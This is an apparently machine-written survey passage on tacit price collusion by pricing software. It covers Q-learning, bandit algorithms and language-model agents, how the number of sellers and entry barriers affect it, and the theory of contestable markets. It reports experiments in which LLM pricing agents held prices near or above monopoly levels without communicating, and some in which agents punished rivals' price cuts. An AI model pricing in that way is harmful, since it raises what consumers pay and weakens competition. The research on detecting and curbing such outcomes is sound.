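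These results depend on the program's strategy. Normann and Sternberg found in a simpler market that one program playing tit-for-tat, which copies its rivals' last move, made three-seller markets more collusive. When Werner tried programs that punished for longer and that people couldn't exploit, prices were lower, apparently because people found the strategies too complicated. A punishment strong enough for three sellers may therefore be harder for a human rival to recognise.

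### When high prices come from poor learning

Even for two Q-learning programs, *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) disputes our assumption so far that the threat of punishment keeps prices high. The paper simplifies Calvano's market so that each program can charge only the competitive or the monopoly price, which makes it possible to identify every equilibrium.

Of 1,000 runs, 41% ended with both programs playing win-stay, lose-shift, 2% with both playing grim trigger, and about 4% in permanent competition. In the remaining 53%, the final strategies were not an equilibrium, so at least one program could have earned more by changing its strategy, although prices may still have been high. Den Boer and colleagues also show that strategies they don't regard as collusive can produce the same price war and recovery after a forced price cut.

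Calvano and colleagues have evidence against the view that the programs simply learned badly. In more than 95% of cases in their two-program market, a forced price cut was unprofitable for the program that made it. About half of the runs ended in an exact equilibrium, and in the others the programs typically gave up very little profit. Most of the profit gain disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory or had them maximize only immediate profit. If bad learning explained the high prices, it is not clear why taking away the programs' ability to punish price cuts should restore competition.

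In Calvano's simulations, Δ fell from 85% to 64% when a third program joined, then rose to about 75% when the programs experimented more. Both changes are the opposite of what we would expect if too little exploration explained these results, as Abada and Lambin have suggested it does for many seemingly collusive prices. Adding a third program spreads the same experiments over a larger table, so it should have moved prices closer to monopoly, and more experiments should have moved them further from it.

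This may not hold for other programs. In Calvano's simulations, the programs eventually stop experimenting, so they can then rely on each other's behavior. According to the 2026 paper by Bichler and colleagues discussed below, Abada and others have since found that Q-learning programs don't collude if they experiment enough. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices became competitive when programs also worked out what they would have earned at other prices.

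If high prices come from poor learning, the critical discount factor δ* doesn't determine whether they last, because the programs have not learned that undercutting is profitable. The number of sellers can still matter, because it affects how often programs try the high price together. In den Boer's simulations, two programs that have settled on the low price can discover the benefits of a joint high price only if both try it in the same round. When win-stay, lose-shift first becomes an equilibrium, each program still experiments in 29% of rounds and tries the high price in half of those, so both try it together about once in 47 rounds. At the same rate, three programs would all try it together about once in 320 rounds, and five about once in 15,000. These coincidences become rarer as the programs experiment less.

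### Programs that ignore their rivals

Bandit algorithms are a clearer case of high prices without punishment. They track the average profit from each price and do not use rivals' prices. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus to the average for rarely tried prices, then picks the price with the highest total. It uses randomness only to break ties.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studied two bandit algorithms that each choose between a high and a low price. Identical algorithms without randomness always ended up preferring the high price, while algorithms that kept experimenting randomly at a constant rate never did. When the randomness faded over time, either outcome was possible. The paper calls the high-price outcome "naive collusion", but it is not collusion as defined here, because neither algorithm can respond to a price cut.

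Identical programs end up at a high price because they change their prices together. Suppose ten copies of one program sell in Werner's market and always choose the same price. Each earns 24 when they all charge 4 and 18 when they all charge 3, so each learns that 4 is better. None ever charges 3 alone, so none learns that doing so would earn 180. The number of sellers makes no difference as long as the copies always charge the same price.

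Small differences matter more as the number of sellers grows. Suppose all of a program's rivals match its price in a share s of rounds, and in the other rounds only one seller charges 3. Charging 4 then earns the program an average of 240s/n, and charging 3 earns it 180s/n + 180(1 − s). The program prefers 4 only if

s > 3n/(3n + 1)

For two sellers, this is the same condition Douglas and colleagues derive. It requires rivals to match the program in at least 86% of rounds with two sellers, 90% with three, 92% with four and 97% with ten. If each rival independently fails to match in 5% of rounds, all of them match in 95% of rounds with two sellers, just over 90% with three and 86% with four. On these assumptions, high prices survive with two or three sellers but not with four. Undercutting becomes more attractive here too, because the programs sometimes cut prices alone by accident and learn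 how profitable this is.

Douglas and colleagues also expect more sellers, and more varied ones, to weaken the effect, but they didn't simulate this. They did find that two programs can collude without being identical. When two UCB programs had different exploration settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games ended with both preferring the high price. When one program started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38% of 71,000 games ended that way.

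Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, simulated several bandit algorithms with different numbers of sellers in winner-takes-all, logit and other markets. Of the bandits, only UCB produced lasting high prices, and only when every seller used the same version. The effect was much smaller with more than three sellers. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly became competitive. Bichler and colleagues see less reason for concern about this kind of software when sellers choose their algorithms independently. The risk is greater if many sellers use the same vendor's program, though random differences in the buyers they face would tend to stop the copies from changing prices in sync.

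Sellers may also have little reason to keep using software that ignores rivals' prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) analyses programs that estimate demand from noisy sales. If all the programs ignore rivals' prices and gradually stop experimenting, prices can settle at many levels, some close to the monopoly price. But a seller that includes rivals' prices earns more than the sellers that don't. Each seller therefore does best to include them, and once all sellers do, prices become competitive.

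Wu and Zeevi show that this holds for any number of sellers. Their programs also avoid the rapid growth of Q-learning's table, because each additional rival adds only one number to estimate. But the programs try to maximize immediate profit given the prices they expect from rivals, and don't try to influence rivals' later prices. Easier learning therefore leads them to the competitive price, whereas it helped Calvano's three programs, which valued future profit, to collude.

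## Language-model pricing agents as firms are added

Language-model pricing agents can reach high prices within a few dozen rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed this in 2024 with two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's logit market. According to Lee's summary, each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, and prices rose above the competitive level although the agents could not communicate and nobody had mentioned coordination. The wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that one prompt emphasised avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, while the other included the point that a price below the competitor's can increase sales.

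### Two to five sellers with the same model

Keppo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two, three, four and five sellers in the same logit market. Every agent used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In each round, the prompt included the number of sellers, the agent's unit cost, and an instruction to maximise profit with a discount factor of 0.95. It also included the agent's previous plan and up to 100 rounds of history, with the agent's own sales and profits and all sellers' prices. The agent had to work out demand from these figures. It replied with a price, a reason and a plan for later rounds.

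There were ten runs for each number of sellers. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds at the latest. Runs with two sellers met this price test after 195 rounds on average, those with three after 208 and those with four after 542. No run with five sellers met it.

Keppo and colleagues report prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measure all four prices against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price is lower with more sellers. The table below therefore compares each price with the competitive price for that number of sellers and converts it to the profit gain Δ. To distinguish Δ from percentage mark-ups, this section gives it as a decimal, so 0.85 here means the same as 85% in the previous section.

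| Sellers | Average price | Reported mark-up | Competitive price | Mark-up over that price | Monopoly price | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 | 0.36 |

The conversion assumes that all sellers charge the average price. For five sellers, only the lowest price in the final round is available, so the true mark-up was probably above 15%.

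The corrected figures for five sellers, a mark-up of 15% and over a third of the possible gain, are still well above the competitive level. They don't support Keppo and colleagues' claim that increasing the number of agents breaks up collusion, as a mark-up of 3% would have. Adding the fourth and fifth sellers weakened collusion a great deal, much as it did for the deep Q-networks, but prices didn't fall to the competitive level within 1,000 rounds.

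The convergence test also accounts for part of the slower convergence, because a single stray price restarts the count of 100 rounds and more sellers produce more stray prices. If each seller independently strayed in 1% of rounds, a given stretch of 100 rounds would have no stray prices 13% of the time with two sellers and less than 1% of the time with five.

### Why the mark-up rose with a third seller

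Three sellers charged more than two did, partly because adding a seller to a logit market changes both benchmark prices. The competitive price falls because each seller has more rivals to lose buyers to. The monopoly price rises because the products differ slightly, so a buyer with more to choose from is more likely to find one worth paying a high price for. The percentage mark-up can therefore grow while sellers get no closer to full collusion. With Calvano's Q-learning programs, for example, the mark-up stayed about the same while Δ fell.

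In Keppo's experiment, though, Δ rose as well. If three sellers had had the same Δ as two sellers (0.91), they would have charged about 1.84, or 34% above their competitive price. They actually charged 2.00, or 46% above it. So the change in benchmarks accounts for about half of the increase from 22% to 46%, and the other half comes from a move towards the monopoly price.

The sellers may have made that move because 2.00 is a round number, which makes it a natural focal price. With these settings, it is also the exact monopoly price for three sellers. The average price varied very little between the ten runs, which fits this explanation, but two sellers didn't settle at 2.00 even though they too would have earned more there than at 1.80. Running the experiment with different costs, so that the monopoly price isn't a round number, would help to show whether the sellers found the monopoly price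 or just settled on a round number.

Even ten sellers could sustain the monopoly price in this market at δ = 0.95, so the critical discount factor alone can't explain the fall with four and five sellers. Keppo and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty about what rivals will do, noting that agents in three-seller markets wrote confidently about keeping in line with competitors, while agents in five-seller markets wrote about the danger of being undercut. We would expect this pattern if more sellers make a common price riskier to try, but it is weak evidence because a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price.

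An agent might also charge less simply because it reads in its prompt that it has four rivals. The model's training text presumably included economics textbooks that link more competitors to lower prices. Researchers could test this explanation by stating the wrong number of sellers in the prompt while leaving the market unchanged.

### Four sellers, four models

Lee kept the number of sellers at four and varied the model instead. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash, the cheapest versions from their four providers, with reasoning set to the lowest available level. The logit market was the same as Keppo's. Lee prompted the agents to maximize long-run cumulative profit and told them the number of sellers, the cost and the permitted price range, from 0 to 5. Agents also saw the last 20 rounds and two short notes they had written to themselves.

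Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds. Lee counts a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

| Models in the market | Average price | Δ | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
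| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Replacing four Claude agents with four DeepSeek agents reduced Δ by 0.55, as much as Δ fell for Keppo's agents when the market grew from two sellers to five. An authority that knew only the number of sellers could therefore say little about whether profits would be near the monopoly level or close to the competitive one.

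Prices also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Half of the all-DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price after a series of small price cuts, while the other half settled between about 1.6 and 2.2. So even with the same four agents and instructions, chance events in the early rounds could determine whether buyers paid a competitive price.

GPT's average price of 2.62 was far above the monopoly price of 2.05, so its negative Δ is not a sign of fierce competition. Δ measures profit, and sellers can lose profit by charging too much as well as too little. If all four sellers charge 3.00, about 93% of potential buyers buy nothing, and each seller earns 34 per 1,000 potential buyers, compared with 82 under competition and 201 under monopoly. This gives a Δ of −0.40. If all four charge about 2.71, Δ is zero because they earn the same profit as at the competitive price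 of 1.33.

In 14 of the 20 all-GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. Lee calculates that buyers in the all-GPT market were worse off on average than they would have been under a monopoly. Either high or low prices can make Δ negative, and low prices contributed to the results for GPT paired with Claude or DeepSeek, where a few runs ended with prices below cost. Readers can therefore mistake overpricing for competition when a study reports only Δ, so studies should report prices too.

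### Punishment or inertia

Lee's data give some reason to doubt that the threat of punishment kept these prices high. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their price about half the time after a rival newly undercut them. In later rounds, Gemini agents did so only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%.

Undercutting could also be profitable. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek sellers ended up charging 1.79 on average and the Gemini sellers 1.85. The DeepSeek sellers earned more, with a Δ of 0.87 against 0.59, and the gap persisted because the Gemini sellers rarely responded. If the threat of punishment had been keeping prices high, undercutting should have left the DeepSeek sellers worse off.

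The prices may instead have stayed high because the agents stopped changing them. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell over the first 30 rounds or so, except in four of the all-Gemini runs, where all four sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned by competing. After those early rounds, Gemini agents changed their price in only 8% of rounds and Claude agents in only 3%. If this explanation is right, the final price depends on where the agents start and how soon they stop adjusting, and extra sellers matter mainly because any one of them might keep cutting its price.

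This doesn't rule out punishment. In the round after a cut, Claude agents' prices were within 0.02 of the undercutting rival's 59% of the time, but the agents had lowered their prices only 18% of the time, so many of the late cuts were probably tiny. An agent that ignores a cut of 0.01 might still respond to a rival that drops to 1.50. The market also has three rivals, so if each responds independently to a fifth of price cuts, at least one responds to about half of them. Lee recorded only the cuts that agents made on their own. A better test would be to force one agent to make a large cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with their programs.

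Keppo's experiment has the same gap, since it classifies prices as collusive if they are stable and above the competitive level. It does include one useful check, in which two agents with a discount factor of 0 settled at exactly the competitive price, 1.47. The patient agents' high prices therefore depended on being told to value later profit. That fits collusion, but it could also mean that the model associates long-term thinking with high prices.

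### Markets that mix different models

Lee found that mixing different models had no general effect on prices, although it should lower them if prices are high mainly because identical programs coordinate more easily. The average Δ was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which two sellers using models from different providers colluded about as much as two sellers using the same model.

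Which models were in the market mattered more. Two Gemini and two Claude agents together reached a Δ of 0.92, higher than either model achieved alone. Gemini agents started with the highest price and stopped cutting it while it was still high, and the other agents then settled near that price. Claude agents started lower, and DeepSeek rivals pulled them down further before prices stopped changing. These differences between pairs are only suggestive, because none remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

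The evidence is somewhat stronger for the market with one agent of each model. Its Δ of 0.02 was well below the average of 0.40 for single-model markets, and half of its runs ended close to the competitive price. Unlike in the all-GPT market, the low Δ mostly reflects low prices, which averaged 1.41. Diversity may therefore protect buyers when every seller uses a different model, but it did not do so reliably when four sellers shared two models.

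One unstable model was usually enough to keep prices from settling. Prices settled in 11 of the 100 runs with GPT agents, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. Adding sellers makes it more likely that at least one uses such a model. If sellers chose among the four models at random, the chance that none used GPT would be 56% with two sellers, 32% with four and 6% with ten. But prices can be high even when they don't settle. Gemini and GPT agents together charged 2.06 on average, almost exactly the monopoly price.

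The agent that keeps the price up also tends to earn the least from it. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude sellers more than Gemini sellers, and all three more than GPT sellers. A firm that noticed this would have reason to replace Gemini with a model that follows rivals' prices but stays slightly below them. If several firms did so, no agent would be left to keep the price up. Lee's experiment fixes each seller's model from the start, so it may overstate how long prices in such markets would stay up.

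In Keppo and colleagues' tests of other two-seller mixtures, prices were lower when the sellers used different kinds of algorithm than when they used language models of different sizes. When an agent with 32 billion parameters faced one with 14 billion, prices were 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as for two large agents, but took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. In the run they describe in detail, the larger agent held a steady price while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. When a language-model agent faced a Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

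### Five and six firms that choose output

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) studied firms that choose how much to produce rather than what to charge, with the market price depending on total output. GPT-4 chose both output and cost-reducing investment for five firms, whose market shares under competition would range from 5% to 35%. In three runs of 300 rounds, average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four larger firms produced less than they would under competition, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its competitive profit.

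With six firms, prices were roughly 8% to 20% above the competitive level. With two firms, the average price was between 10% and more than 80% above it, depending on the run. The lower prices with six firms may not be due to the number of firms, because the two firms were equal in size and those in the five- and six-firm markets were not. The percentages are also hard to compare with those from the logit market, because this model has no finite monopoly price to measure them against. Buyers spend the same total amount at any price, so firms acting together could always raise their profit by producing less.

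The experiment shows that high prices with five or six firms are possible outside Keppo's and Lee's market. Poor optimisation is also a less likely explanation for them here. When GPT-4 faced a single rival that always produced the competitive amount, it found the most profitable response in all three runs, and the investment decisions in the five-firm market were close to the best available. Deshpande and Jacobson infer that the agents restricted output deliberately. But they didn't force a firm to overproduce and observe the reaction, so they can't tell whether a threat of punishment kept output low.

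They also replaced the agents of the largest firms with a program that always chose the most profitable output given what rivals had produced in the previous round. Replacing the largest firm's agent brought prices closer to the competitive level, and replacing the agents of the two largest firms, which together had 60% of the market, brought prices almost down to that level. The three remaining agents evidently didn't keep the price high by themselves, so the number of firms using language models may matter as much as the total number of firms.

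### What the agents can see

Firms also have to decide what information to give an agent and how often to consult it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, varied these settings one at a time, mostly using Gemini 3 Flash. They started with two agents in the logit market. Each agent set a price every round and saw a full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices. The agents charged about the monopoly price.

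Asking the agents for probabilities over possible prices, instead of a single price, made little difference. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary each roughly halved the gap between the agents' price and the competitive price, and doing both narrowed it further. When the agents also chose probabilities and updated them only every 50 rounds, prices were 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

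The same pattern appeared in a winner-takes-all market, where two agents with full records kept prices high, while two agents with summaries and no access to rival prices competed prices down to near cost. Consumers kept about 15% of the total gains from trade in the first case and 95% in the second. A full record of prices gets longer with every seller, so a firm that pays for each word the model reads may prefer a summary when it has twenty rivals. More sellers might then lower prices partly because each agent sees less detail about its rivals.

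Bichler and colleagues also ran winner-takes-all markets with three and four sellers. The cost was 0.10 and the highest price buyers would pay was 0.36. Three agents with full records charged 0.26 in the last 100 rounds. Four such agents reached 0.36 by round 74 and stayed there until the run ended at round 300, though any of them could have almost quadrupled its profit for one round by charging slightly less. But three-seller markets that mixed agents with full records and agents with summaries ended close to the competitive price.

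Bichler and colleagues say that these single runs don't measure the effect of adding a seller. But one run is enough to show that four language-model agents selling identical goods can hold the monopoly price, even where a small price cut would win every buyer.

### From small models to the strongest ones

Most of this evidence comes from small, cheap or older models. Lee deliberately used the cheapest versions available, and Deshpande and Jacobson ran GPT-4 between August 2024 and March 2025. Firms with valuable products can afford better models, which may avoid some of the mistakes that led to these results.

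Some of the mistakes were very costly. In a market where all four sellers charge 3.00, one that cut its price to 1.80 would earn about 16 times as much until the others responded. A stronger model would probably notice this, and the price would start to fall. If the price stopped falling near the monopoly level, the sellers' profits would rise. But a stronger model might also notice that undercutting a frozen price of 1.90 is profitable, which could bring competition to markets where prices are high only because of inertia. Stronger models might also understand how to punish price cuts and why the threat matters. So we can't assume that they would produce the same results with fewer errors.

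When comparing different models, a higher percentage mark-up does not necessarily mean stronger collusion. Keppo and colleagues report that two GPT-5-mini sellers set prices 57% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for the DeepSeek model. However, GPT-5-mini's average price of 2.31 was well above the monopoly price of 1.92, and the corresponding Δ is only about 0.14. When told to care only about immediate profit, two GPT-5-mini agents charged about 1.05, even though either could have more than tripled its profit by raising its own price to 1.30. In both cases, the model broadly followed its instructions but did not find the most profitable price.

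Instructions can affect prices more than the number of sellers does. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, a much bigger change than adding three sellers to the DeepSeek market produced. This finding is of limited use to regulators, because firms have little reason to give such an instruction and outsiders can't easily check whether they have.

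More reasoning seems to affect who earns the profit more than whether prices are high. Bichler and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra in their winner-takes-all market with two sellers, one of which saw summaries instead of full records. With reasoning switched off, both sellers charged 0.36 in almost every round and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the price was still 0.34, but the seller with the full record undercut its rival and took 96% of the profit. Each result again comes from a single run.

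*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) is the most direct comparison of market structures across a wider range of models. Lee and Park tested nine models in the logit market, first with two sellers and then with three, for 300 rounds each. The three proprietary models, including GPT-5, kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three sellers. Apart from this experiment and Keppo's, few have varied the number of equal sellers while keeping the model and the market the same, and only Keppo's went beyond three sellers with repeated runs. It is therefore uncertain how much a fourth or fifth seller would weaken collusion between the strongest current models.

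## Why entry barriers protect collusive prices

The experiments described so far fix the number of sellers in advance. In real markets, high prices attract new sellers, so collusion also depends on how easily they can enter. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) review research on price-fixing cartels. They call entry one of the biggest challenges cartels face, and note that most theoretical models leave it out or assume it doesn't happen.

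### What keeps new sellers out

One kind of barrier is a sunk cost, meaning money a seller can't recover if it leaves the market. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, uses airlines as an example. An airline that gives up a route can sell the aircraft, but it can't recover what it spent on advertising or working out its schedules. For a new seller on an online marketplace, the main sunk costs may be advertising and the losses it makes while it has few reviews.

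Regulation is another barrier, and established sellers often ask for it. Levenstein and Suslow report that salt producers sought state regulation to keep outsiders away, potash producers sought export tariffs, and citric acid producers sought antidumping protection. A third barrier is lack of access to customers or data. Some cartels sold through a joint agency that excluded outsiders from distribution, and an online entrant may lack the sales records it needs to price well.

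Finally, a new seller may stay away because of how it expects incumbents to react. Stiglitz stresses that an entrant cares about its profit after it arrives, not the price beforehand. A high price is no reason to enter if it will disappear as soon as the new seller arrives. This barrier depends on how quickly and strongly incumbents respond, so pricing software can raise it without a change in costs or regulation.

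### Entry that ends collusion

Easy entry undermines collusion in three ways, and the first is by making its future less certain. Suppose that in each period there is a probability λ that a new seller arrives and collusion ends for good. A seller then values each unit of the next period's collusive profit at δ(1 − λ) instead of δ, because that profit arrives only if nobody has entered. In the winner-takes-all market with finely divisible prices, the earlier condition, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, therefore becomes

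δ(1 − λ) ≥ 1 − 1/n

At δ = 0.95 a week, this gives the following limits:

| Sellers | Highest weekly risk of entry | Average wait for entry at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 30% | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 16% | 6 weeks |
| 10 | 5% | 19 weeks |

Two sellers can collude even if they expect the collusion to last only about two weeks, but ten can collude only if they expect it to last for months. The risk of entry is therefore a greater obstacle to collusion when there are more sellers. A weekly entry risk of 5% doesn't stop two or three sellers from colluding, but it lowers the largest number that can collude from 20 to 10.

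Fast repricing weakens this effect too. If sellers respond to each other within an hour, the relevant risk is that of entry in the next hour, which is tiny. At the same weekly risk of 5%, the limit falls from 3,275 sellers to 1,638, which is still more than almost any market contains. Sellers therefore have no reason to undercut each other before a new competitor enters, but entry still ends collusion after 20 weeks on average, however fast their software is.

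The formula assumes that nobody knows when entry will happen. If everyone knows that entry will end collusion on a certain date, for example when a patent expires, collusion can unravel much earlier. In the last week before that date, sellers have no future collusive profit to protect, so each undercuts. Expecting this, they have no reason to hold the price in the week before either, and so on back to the present.

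### Entry that adds another colluding seller

An entrant may instead join in the collusion, which raises n. Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos (2014), in *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?*, analyse two incumbents that expect a third seller and will give it an equal share. In the winner-takes-all market, two sellers with no prospect of entry need a δ of at least 1/2. In the last period before entry, however, a seller that holds the price earns half the monopoly profit now and only a third in each later period. This is better than undercutting if

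1/2 + δ/(3(1 − δ)) ≥ 1

which requires a δ of at least 3/5. After entry, the threshold is 2/3. An expected entrant therefore makes collusion harder even before it arrives. If demand grows at a rate g, these thresholds apply to (1 + g)δ.

The number of sellers that enter depends on the sunk cost of entry. In a market like Werner's but with 60,000 buyers a week and finely divisible prices, sellers have no production costs, buyers will pay up to 4, and the monopoly profit is 240,000 a week. If n sellers split this profit equally forever, each share is worth 4.8 million/n today at δ = 0.95. If entry costs 480,000, new sellers join until there are ten. The price is still 4, so buyers gain nothing, and the ten sellers together have spent 4.8 million on entry, the full present value of the monopoly profit. Stiglitz argues more generally that entry into a market where firms collude can waste resources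 and leave consumers little better off.

If entry costs only 200,000, up to 24 sellers can cover their costs by sharing the monopoly profit, but no more than 20 can sustain collusion. The threshold is a sunk cost of 240,000, which is one week's monopoly profit. Above it, entry stops before sellers lose the incentive to collude.

### Entering briefly to undercut the incumbents

The third possibility is that a new seller charges slightly less than the incumbents, serves the whole market until they respond, and then leaves. If the monopoly profit is π per week, the response takes L weeks and the entrant can't recover a cost of F, this is profitable only if

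πL > F

(Discounting matters little over such short periods.) The next table applies this to the market with a weekly monopoly profit of 240,000. Its last column gives the highest price the incumbents can charge without attracting brief entry when the sunk cost is 30,000.

| Response time | Most a brief entrant can earn before costs | Highest price that keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 240,000 | 0.50 |
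| 1 day | 34,286 | 3.50 |
| 1 hour | 1,429 | 4.00 |

If the incumbents take a week to respond to entry, they must keep their price down to an eighth of the monopoly price to deter it. They can charge the full monopoly price if they respond within an hour and nothing else changes. Stiglitz derives the same pattern for a single incumbent and concludes that when responses are fast, even a small entry cost may let that incumbent behave as a monopolist.

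A fast response can therefore deter entry, as an entry barrier does. A market that looks open to anyone may offer a newcomer no profitable way in. This is a serious argument that algorithms make market structure matter less, but it depends on three assumptions.

Incumbents may not notice an entrant at once, because software that checks known rivals every few minutes may miss a new seller until someone adds it to the list. If that takes a week, incumbents take a week to respond, however often their software changes prices.

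The incumbents must also be willing to match the entrant's price. Suppose a newcomer charges 3 but can serve only 1,000 of the 60,000 buyers. Ignoring it costs the incumbents 4,000 a week, while cutting their own price to 3 costs them about 60,000, so they do better to ignore it. If they keep doing so, the entrant earns 3,000 a week, which at δ = 0.95 is worth 60,000, twice the sunk cost. An automatic rule that matches every lower price would deter such entrants, but it would be very expensive for its owner if one entered anyway. Several small entrants could also together take enough business to make a response worthwhile.

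The last assumption is that the entrant earns nothing once the incumbents have responded. This is true for identical goods, but in the logit market each seller earns some profit even under full competition. With 60,000 potential buyers a week, a fifth seller would earn about 3,700 a week under competition, a stream with a present value of about 74,000. It would enter at a sunk cost of 30,000 even if it knew that prices would fall immediately. Fast repricing is therefore a weaker barrier where products differ, and additional sellers also do less to reduce the incentive to collude in those markets.

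### Contestable markets

The idea of brief entry comes from the theory of contestable markets, which William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed in the early 1980s. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defines a contestable market as having absolutely free entry and absolutely costless exit. Free entry means a newcomer is at no disadvantage in technology or perceived quality, and can judge its prospects by the prices incumbents charge before it arrives. Costless exit means it can recover everything it spent on entering. It can then "hit and run", collecting a profit before prices change and leaving if the incumbents fight back.

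In such a market, no seller can earn more than a normal return on its investment, even if it is the only one. If there are two or more sellers, the price must also equal the cost of producing one more unit. If it were higher, an entrant could slightly undercut one incumbent, take all its customers and a few of another's, and earn more than the incumbent did. Baumol emphasises that two sellers can be enough for this result, so performance does not improve gradually as firms are added. If real markets worked this way, an authority worried about algorithmic collusion could ignore the number of sellers and look only at the cost of entry and exit.

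Baumol presents perfect contestability as a benchmark and says that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable. Critics doubted its usefulness. One early objection, according to *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure* (Amavilah, 2012), was that the theory assumes incumbents take longer to change their prices than entrants take to arrive, sell and leave.

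Stiglitz shows that even a tiny sunk cost can protect a monopoly price. Suppose an entrant must spend one euro it can't recover, and the incumbent cuts its price to cost as soon as the entrant arrives. The entrant would earn nothing and lose its euro, so it stays out and the incumbent charges the monopoly price. The more fiercely firms would compete after entry, the less the threat of entry restrains the incumbent's price beforehand. Stiglitz also doubts that prices are slower to change than production. Airlines were the best-known example of a supposedly contestable industry, but their fares typically fell quickly when a competitor entered a route and rose quickly when it left. Some observers argued that when airlines didn't respond, it was only because they feared antitrust prosecution.

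Pricing algorithms make this criticism stronger, because they shorten the response from days or weeks to hours or minutes. But online marketplaces can also reduce sunk costs, since a new seller may not need its own shop or delivery network. The outcome depends on whether the response time or the sunk cost falls faster. In the example, suppose the response time falls from a week to an hour and the sunk cost falls from 30,000 to 300. The highest price that keeps brief entrants out is then 0.84, not much above the original 0.50. If the response time instead falls to a minute, the incumbents can charge 4 again. This helps explain why the competition authorities could not say whether algorithms raise or lower entry barriers overall.

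### How collusion can survive free entry

Correia-da-Silva and colleagues compare several ways colluding firms might react to a permanent entrant. In the harshest, which they trace to Joseph Harrington (1989) and Rune Stenbacka (1990), incumbents treat the entrant like a cartel member that has undercut them. They start a price war that leaves it no profit, so any positive entry cost is enough to keep it out. If the threat deters entry, the price war never happens and the incumbents keep the whole monopoly profit.

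An entrant may not believe that incumbents will punish it for entering. Once it has paid the entry cost, the incumbents would earn more by sharing the market than by punishing it, and an entrant that expects them to share will come in. The threat of punishment therefore deters entry only if incumbents can commit to carrying it out. A pricing program provides this commitment only until its owner changes the program, as with punishment among incumbents.

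*Sustainable Collusion in Oligopoly with Free Entry* (Friedman and Thisse, 1994) shows that collusion can survive even if firms can't prevent entry. In the model, incumbents admit each newcomer gradually, so it earns only a little more at first than it would under competition but eventually earns as much as they do. New firms can enter, up to the largest number that could survive under competition. The incumbents keep earning extra profit because collusion makes the market only slightly more attractive to a newcomer than competition would.

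Suppose four sellers in the market of 60,000 buyers admit a fifth. Entry would be worth 960,000 to the newcomer if it got an equal share of the profit immediately, but only about 324,000 if it got 2% for 26 weeks and a fifth afterwards. A sunk cost of 480,000 would keep it out in the second case but not the first. But the incumbents can't make the newcomer wait too long. If it had to wait 40 weeks for its full share, cooperating would be worth only about 207,000, less than the 240,000 it could earn by undercutting at once. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues likewise find that the entrant is the firm most tempted to undercut, especially just after it arrives, which makes gradual admission harder to sustain than immediate admission.

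Gradual admission also requires the sellers to divide the market unequally for a while. In a winner-takes-all market, sellers charging the same price split the buyers equally, so the newcomer would have to charge more than the others most of the time. This may be hard to arrange between programs that can't communicate. On a marketplace where buyers avoid sellers with few reviews, the unequal split might happen without any arrangement, since a new seller starts with few customers even at the same price.

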